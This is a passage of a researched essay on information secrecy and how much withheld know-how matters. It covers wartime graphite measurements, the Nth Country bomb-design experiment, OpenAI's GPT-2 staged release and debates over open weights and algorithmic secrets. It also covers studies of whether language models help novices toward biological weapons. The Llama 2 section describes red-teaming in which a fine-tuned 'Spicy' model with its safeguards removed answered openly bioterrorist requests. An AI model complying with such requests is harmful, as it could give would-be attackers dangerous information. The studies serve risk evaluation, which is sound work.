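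Bothe also missed the boron in his graphite. Boron captures neutrons far more strongly than carbon does, and much of it escaped as vapour when he burned the sample. The table gives some of the wartime figures in millibarns, with the corrected values from Park and colleagues.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, which Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
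| Purified American graphite, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, according to Bothe in 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, according to Anderson and Fermi in 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Bothe's measurement was therefore roughly right for the graphite he had, though badly wrong for pure carbon. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite. When Park and colleagues added that much boron and a trace of cadmium to simulated pure carbon, the result was within 1% of Bothe's corrected measurement.

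The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Two weeks before Bothe's test, Fermi burned a sample and also found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but a manufacturer's physicist dismissed the idea for much the same reason as Bothe. The breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made its graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. In May 1942 a test with this graphite reached a k of 0.995. The government then gave graphite production its highest wartime priority, and Fermi's team started the first reactor that December.

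### Whether the withheld value mattered

Weart argues that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That value agreed with Heisenberg's estimate and was less than half of Bothe's, so German physicists would have had good reason to suspect Bothe's graphite sample rather than carbon itself. Halban and Kowarski, who had fled to Britain, also overestimated carbon's absorption, but unlike Bothe, they could eventually compare their work with Fermi's.

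However, the Germans discovered the boron without Fermi's help. Hanle reported it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army acknowledged the impurity in a February 1942 review but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was severely short of all coke. Park and colleagues therefore see the decision as a reasonable response to shortages. They cite a 1980 calculation that a reactor built with the Siemens graphite would have been so much larger than the American one as to be impractical.

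Some evidence supports the other side. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of a heat treatment Siemens later used, which does not remove boron.

Germany's programme also had problems unrelated to carbon. In early 1942 the army was willing to support uranium research only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future, and handed the work over to a civilian ministry. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* cites the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists did not think anyone could build nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a 2015 case study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's whole campaign probably reduced the German project's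 expected progress, but may have made little actual difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

The carbon value was probably not a critical ingredient for Germany, since a physicist who knew it would still have needed pure graphite. Whether it was critical for other countries is less clear. Weart notes that Soviet and British scientists also neglected carbon at first, and Germany's shortage of coke is not evidence of what they might have done with Fermi's result.

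That result was also partly luck. According to Park and colleagues, Anderson and Fermi had used commercial graphite whose true cross-section was above 5 millibarns, and errors in their method probably lowered their result to 3.0. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Publishing the 3.0 figure in 1940 would have given German scientists a more encouraging number than the experiment justified.

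### What secrecy cost

One criticism of Szilard is that keeping his ideas about chain reactions secret made it harder for him to recruit help between 1934 and 1940, which may have delayed everyone, not just Germany. But Szilard recalled that he described the idea to several physicists, including Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and none were enthusiastic. Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard also had trouble raising money for experiments after 1939, when fission was public knowledge. Secrecy may have made his isolation worse, but it was not the main cause.

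Secrecy can also reveal information. German scientists reportedly noticed when American journals stopped publishing on fission. The gap could suggest that the Americans took the subject seriously, though it could not reveal how much carbon absorbs neutrons. That hint probably mattered less in Germany, where the army was already funding uranium research, than it would have in a country that had not yet started.

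Secrecy also prevents scientists from correcting each other's mistakes. The German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron measurements. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had used those measurements and the better scattering value he adopted by 1944, he would have put pure carbon at 5.0 millibarns, almost exactly the later American figure.

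Scientists who withheld their work also risked losing credit for it. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who were not yet established, and Breit planned to eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. These measures could protect reputations, but they did not help researchers who needed the results sooner.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After the war, many people believed that the atomic bomb had a secret that someone could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). By the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning any nation that might acquire the bomb next. The nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, decided to find out how much such a country could do without secret information.

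The experiment began in May 1964 with two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and worked on it half-time. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them was a weapons specialist. Selden had studied liquid helium, and Pipkorn had studied solids under high pressure. Dobson had researched radioactive decay but had never taken a course in nuclear physics.

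*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes their task as designing a credible nuclear explosive powerful enough to have military value. They could use any unclassified publication and ask for calculations or experiments, which Livermore staff would carry out or simulate using only public knowledge. They had to make each request in writing, so that they could not learn from an expert's reaction that they were on the right track. The staff answered only the questions they were asked. Frank, who coordinated the technical questions, compared this to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

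The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final report a year later. They chose a plutonium bomb of the type used on Nagasaki, partly because it was a more appealing problem, although they believed they could have designed the simpler uranium type much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. The project took about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation.

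Nobody built the bomb, but in April 1967 Livermore staff gave the designers the results of a hypothetical test, based on the laboratory's own knowledge and calculations. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, reports that Dobson learned the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Livermore's reviewers disagreed with some of the numbers and thought the designers were too confident about the expected yield. Most of the evaluation is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close the design came to failing.

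### Design knowledge and fissile material

The experiment showed that capable physicists, though not necessarily any physicist, could design a bomb in the mid-1960s without classified information. Frank said that the laboratory selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly and that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists who designed the first bombs at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Their success therefore does not show that the discoveries Szilard wanted to hide were unimportant in 1940.

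The rules made some parts of the work easier than they would be for a real country. The designers could use Livermore's computing support and assume that any material could be made in any shape. Dobson and colleagues explain that the laboratory deliberately left out nuclear material production, engineering and fabrication. Other rules made the work harder, because the three could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues and spent a lot of time wording requests and interpreting the answers.

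The laboratory did estimate the cost of the excluded parts. Frank reports a typical figure of $60 million for a reactor and processing plants to produce plutonium, plus about $10 million a year to run them. A separate complex for making five to ten weapons a year would need about 400 staff. According to the report, plutonium production would probably limit how fast the weapons plant could work. A design was necessary, but three people could produce one with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to make the material. The National Security Archive describes access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

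Design information still has value to someone who lacks it. A good design could save a country with its own plutonium years of work, and a less able team might never produce one. The American government still withholds most of the reports' technical content. It has even removed the list of public sources the physicists used, since knowing which publications matter would spare a new team much of the search.

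The experiment also left practical skill largely untested. Engineers learn some of what they need only by making things and working with experienced people, and a written design may not convey it. Livermore never asked a new team to build a device from the drawings, so the experiment cannot show how often such a team would fail.

### Judging in advance and testing afterwards

Szilard and Pegram had to judge the carbon value soon after it was measured, when another country might be about to measure it too. The Livermore test began nineteen years after Hiroshima and took nearly three years. It also depended on evaluators who could assess someone else's bomb design because they already knew how to design one that worked. In 1940 nobody had built a reactor, so nobody could have said with confidence whether a proposed one would work.

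Bothe's experiment was an accidental test of whether the withheld American result could be replicated independently. He was a highly capable physicist with no access to Fermi's value, and his measurement of the same quantity was more than twice as high. His failure may mean that the value was hard to obtain independently and so worth keeping secret, but he also had worse graphite, and historians were still disputing the reason eighty years later. Livermore avoided this ambiguity by letting its designers assume they had whatever materials they needed, so their success doesn't show how hard those materials would be to get.

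## OpenAI's early debate over openness and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted AI to be widespread, and Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. He thought that if many people had AIs, they would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Critics replied that openness could give a careless developer the one thing it lacked, which most of them assumed was an algorithm.

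### The fear of a leaked algorithm

Scott Alexander set out the objection to openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him. Suppose they do, and they discover the basic principles of AI but hold off on building anything dangerous. If they also publish their work, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on his own supercomputer, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon a dangerous AI is built.

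Alexander compared this to sending every household instructions for an atomic bomb that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T engine, and that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. Fissile material is the ingredient that limits real bomb-makers. The instructions are critical in Alexander's story because the bomb doesn't need fissile material and everyone already has the parts.

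He thought AI might be like this because of the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from weak AI to superhuman AI. Researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, and could then reach human level by changing a line of code to raise the number of simulated neurons. He therefore expected scale to matter but to be very easy to increase. He accepted that if progress turned out to be slow and AI easy to control, sharing it would have a real benefit, because no group could gain too much power by being the only one to have it.

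Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, accepted part of this reasoning in a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. That scenario requires a second ingredient besides the published science, since few people would have had the hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. For the time being, he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment.

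### Bostrom's analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. He separated the question of whether openness speeds up AI from whether faster AI is desirable. In the short term, he expected publication to spread existing methods to more users at little cost, but the effect would be small because so much was already public. Over a longer period, forcing every company to be open might discourage investment, because companies could no longer profit from exclusive ideas. A single laboratory choosing to publish its basic research would more plausibly speed up AI.

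He worried most about the period just before advanced AI arrived. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors, which would make it more likely that the winner would have to skip any safety method that caused delay or limited performance. But openness about safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial, because outsiders could then contribute to the safety work and supervise the project's plans.

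Bostrom's list of things to share contains source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but not trained weights, which were the main subject of dispute by 2023.

### What Alexander later thought he had missed

Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), writing that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about compute, training or scaling. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained one could become a frontier laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because people can use an open-weight model but not improve it. That is too strong if taken literally, since fine-tuning can improve a model at particular tasks, but downloading a model does not provide the compute to train a better successor.

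Some people did name the missing ingredients at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing, and he was more worried about large secret projects. In December 2015 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, called open algorithms only a first step. Informed people had therefore pointed to algorithms, compute and data within four months of OpenAI's launch, but they had little basis for ranking the three. Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their measurements of how a language model's performance depends on its size, data and compute until 2020.

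### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, and the larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI published the smallest version first and used what it learned from each release to decide on the next.

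| Month in 2019 | Weights in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people and software learn to detect such text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report |

OpenAI did not release the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. During the nine months of the release, four outside institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, studied how people respond to the model's text and saw diminishing returns from making the model larger.

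OpenAI also looked for misuse. It divided potential attackers into people with little skill, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. It then watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people had discussed misusing GPT-2 on these sites, mostly after the press coverage in February, but that this had declined by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code to carry out their ideas. It concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought.

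The monitoring had two limits. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe states and sophisticated criminals through monitoring, although they were the most likely to have the means to misuse the model. The public also did not have OpenAI's largest model until November, so a lack of misuse before then was direct evidence only about the smaller ones. Staged release can predict the next model's misuse only if that model differs from the last in degree, not in kind, as the Cornell results suggested for GPT-2.

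By November OpenAI had another reason to publish the largest version of GPT-2. It had already described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could reproduce the largest one even if OpenAI withheld it. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy.

### How outsiders rebuilt the model

Less than four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich and later of Conjecture, described his work to replicate it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had taught himself machine learning and had never used a transformer, GPT-2's type of network. The project took him about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google donated the computing time, which was the expensive part. He used it for about a week on a cluster of chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Leahy had not seen OpenAI's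 training code, so he guessed some settings, and he collected his own training text from links on Reddit. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His post includes no test scores, so it does not show that his model was as good as OpenAI's.

Two master's students at Brown University supplied better evidence by training a model of the same size before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two had no experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it filtered its pages, and the students could not get answers from its researchers. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they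 tried. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. The students published the weights, arguing that many others could train such a model and that these models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

GPT-2's weights were therefore not critical for anyone with some technical ability and access to $50,000 of computing. The least skilled people on the forums could not have rebuilt the model, but they could download the students' version. Once a recipe is public and training is cheap, withholding weights protects society only until the first capable person publishes a copy, which in this case took well under a year.

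### Why GPT-4 was different

Later models were far harder to rebuild. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, more than 1,500 times what the Brown replication would have cost. OpenAI had also stopped publishing how it built its models, and its technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, the dataset and the training method. Someone without the weights would have had to raise the money and work out the missing details.

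OpenAI had already changed its release policy in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only through a paid service. OpenAI (2024) said it did this because the income would pay for research and because it could change or withdraw access if people found harmful uses.

Training a given model also gets cheaper over time. According to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt GPT-2 in 2024 for about a seventy-fifth of what the students had estimated five years earlier. A similar fall would bring GPT-4's training cost down to about $1 million, which is too expensive for a student but affordable for many companies and all states. Costs may not fall that fast again, but because they can change, an estimate of how critical a set of weights is should include a date.

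### Aschenbrenner's case for algorithmic secrets

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived the idea that algorithms are the critical ingredient. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to produce them. He thought weights would become vital once a model could do AI research by itself. Until then, he considered it most urgent to protect the methods laboratories were developing, such as reinforcement learning and the use of machine-generated training data. He expected developers to run short of human-written text, after which more compute alone would not produce better models.

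Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead is worth a hundred times as much. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he thought might triple China's computing costs.

Aschenbrenner predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of open-weight models unless their secrets leaked. That has not happened so far. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best open-weight model has stayed about six months behind the frontier for several years. The gap might be small because the secrets matter less than he thought, because they leak, or because other researchers soon rediscover them.

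A more direct test is to compare how much different companies get out of the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But the compute behind the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and the paper attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. On these figures, a rival who stole every method but had few chips could build good small models but would still trail at the frontier.

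The comparison uses company averages, so it misses methods that a company used in only some of its models. Mertens and colleagues found that, within one company, an efficient model could get about 40 times as much out of its compute as an inefficient one. Some of the secrets Aschenbrenner had in mind may account for some of that unexplained variation.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a rate similar to Aschenbrenner's yearly factor. RAND's figure of a halving every eight months describes the same trend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

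Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Most earlier work treated this gain as a single number, but they let it change with C.

They began with ablations on a small transformer. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) or the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM type of network with a transformer, gave 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had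 not tested brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the explanation by training networks of different sizes. They fitted the same kind of curve that OpenAI had used to forecast GPT-4's loss, and the exponent of compute was −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

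The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, until a 2022 study showed that they should increase both equally. The new rule contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. These two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where multipliers can be added together. Nearly all the post-2017 refinements they tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every size.

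These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviewed an earlier version of the work, called the extrapolation heroic and argued that better data also explains much of the progress.

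Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports the point about data, at least for small models. Its researchers trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by 3.7. The baseline dataset was OpenWebText, which the Brown students had made to rebuild GPT-2. The researchers warn that careful data selection may help large models less, and that new designs may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible.

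This evidence doesn't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right about the newest secrets, because Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and studied only pre-training, while he was mostly concerned with methods such as reinforcement learning. But their results weaken his case for converting secrets into equivalent amounts of compute. If a method's value depends on scale, the same secret can multiply effective compute by hundreds for a company with a giant cluster and by less than ten for a small laboratory.

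### Spotting an important method in small experiments

Ablation can therefore mislead when researchers do it at only one model size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important method may show only a modest benefit in a small experiment, and that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A laboratory with little compute would then have trouble recognising a critical algorithm even if it had invented it.

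Testing at several sizes helps because researchers can look for a difference in slope. Gundlach's team saw the transformer's steeper curve in experiments that took three days on eight graphics chips of a type introduced in 2017. But they already knew which architecture had won and could use settings that others had spent years refining. The wide range in their estimate also shows that a small experiment may identify the better method without showing how much better it will become.

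*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a reason not to project this pattern too confidently. It accepts that past methods worked best at large scale, but proposes that researchers may have developed such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that help smaller models, and past experiments would be a poor guide to what they could find.

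A method's dependence on scale has mixed effects for anyone hoping to keep it secret. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that growing compute makes such a method easier to rediscover. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Secrecy would then cause the shortest delay for the rivals with the most compute, who could also gain the most from the method.

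## Llama 2 and the question of help with biological weapons

In 2019, OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used to write propaganda. By 2023, the most serious fear about open weights was that a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon. That July, Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. Within months, researchers from MIT and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tested what information a would-be attacker could get from it.

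### The 2023 experiment

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people around Boston. They ranged from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in viruses. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists who wanted the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and questioned two versions of Llama 2. The ordinary version had Meta's safety training. Developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the altered version, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything. The researchers spent another $20 training it on virology papers, which did not noticeably change its ability.

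They chose the 1918 virus because it had killed 50 to 100 million people but would probably fail to spread today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

Participants had to state their bad intentions openly in every request, because Llama 2's safeguards were weak and a disguised question might have got past them. The researchers hoped this rule would simulate a future model with reliable safeguards.

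The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always complied. No participant collected all the information needed to obtain the virus in one to three hours, though one came very close. Several participants concluded that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain it.

The researchers had a private checklist of the key information. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves and got it every time. But they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore. The participants lost a lot of time to false claims and made-up citations.

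Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the models' safeguards were. They wanted the law to make developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size.

The experiment had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the model added. The researchers anticipated this objection and argued that a model can help without supplying facts unavailable elsewhere, by sparing people the work of finding and understanding many sources. This is plausible, but an internet-only group could have tested it.

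### Kaufman's two claims

In *Public Weights?*, a personal post about his SecureBio colleagues' work, Jeff Kaufman (2023) thought the study had mixed up two claims: that anyone can easily remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and that a model without safeguards already helps people get the key information for causing a pandemic.

Kaufman thought the study supported the claim about safeguards well. The researchers could have shown this without participants by putting the questions to the model themselves.

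He was less sure that the unguarded model made the task easier, and asked for a follow-up study with a group that had no language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%.

Later evidence has strongly supported the claim about safeguards. For example, Casper and colleagues counted thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Whether such a model helps with biological weapons depends on the information it can provide and who is using it. In January 2024 OpenAI published a controlled study of 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Some participants could use a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, while others had only the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better at planning biological threats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

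### Tests of virology knowledge

Models' knowledge has improved greatly since Llama 2. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, including troubleshooting failed experiments. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

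These scores reveal little about whether a beginner could use the knowledge. They are also becoming less useful for comparing models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide much information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that are supposed to matter most for real-world risk.

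In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models help novices with biology tasks, but only those done on a computer. They recruited 57 novices and gave some of them several frontier models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them.

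On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. The table shows other groups' percentage scores on this test and two similar ones.

| Test | Novices with models | Experts with the internet | GPT-5.5 alone, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7 | 22.2 | 52.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 31.0 | 64.7 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 32.5 | 56.2 |

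The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. The novices' results also come from few people, since only ten participants took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did programming tasks.

Models gave novices no advantage in one long virology task, where those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the models' value in other tasks may have come from finding the right information. This explanation is uncertain because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

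### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. These imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that does not cause disease.

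The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have made success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

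The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and they got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

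Hong and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and these results. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A later analysis found that many participants failed before their practical skill could affect the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting the laboratory work in the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones,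 and only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56.

The people who made the right choice may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Still, a lack of correct information held many people back, and a better model can supply that information. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect.

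### What limits an attacker

An attacker needs information, practical skill, materials and the intent to cause harm. The trial is mostly relevant to information and skill, and suggests that they are harder to separate than people often assume.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of practical skill. They point out that "tacit knowledge", or know-how that is hard to write down, ranges from basic manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

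The trial partly supports them. Over half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though they had the materials and did not have to hide their work. An attacker, however, could keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

Machines may also reduce the need for skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

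The trial provides no evidence about how hard it is to get materials or set up a laboratory, since the researchers did both for the participants. The Nth Country Experiment similarly left out plutonium production. Biological materials are easier to get than plutonium, but many attackers would have to order DNA from a supplier, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them.

Intent may be the scarcest ingredient. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, yet deliberate biological attacks are extremely rare. Giving more people the ability could still matter, even if malicious intent stayed as rare. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a group of 30,000 would probably include none, but a group of 3 million would include about three.

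Trained people can also make better use of a model's advice. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.5, thought the model's refusals probably limited its help to novices, but that it might still help experienced users plan their research. Neither the 2026 computer study nor the laboratory trial gave models to trained biologists. OpenAI's 2024 study included experts, who gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but it tested a much older model and the gains were not statistically significant.

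In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found and blocked five concerning uses of its model Claude by scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Biological research that could contribute to a weapon often has a legitimate purpose, so these cases don't prove that anyone meant harm. But Anthropic could notice and stop these uses only because Claude is a closed model.

### What open weights add to closed models

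The marginal risk of open weights is also lower if closed models already answer attackers' dangerous questions freely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

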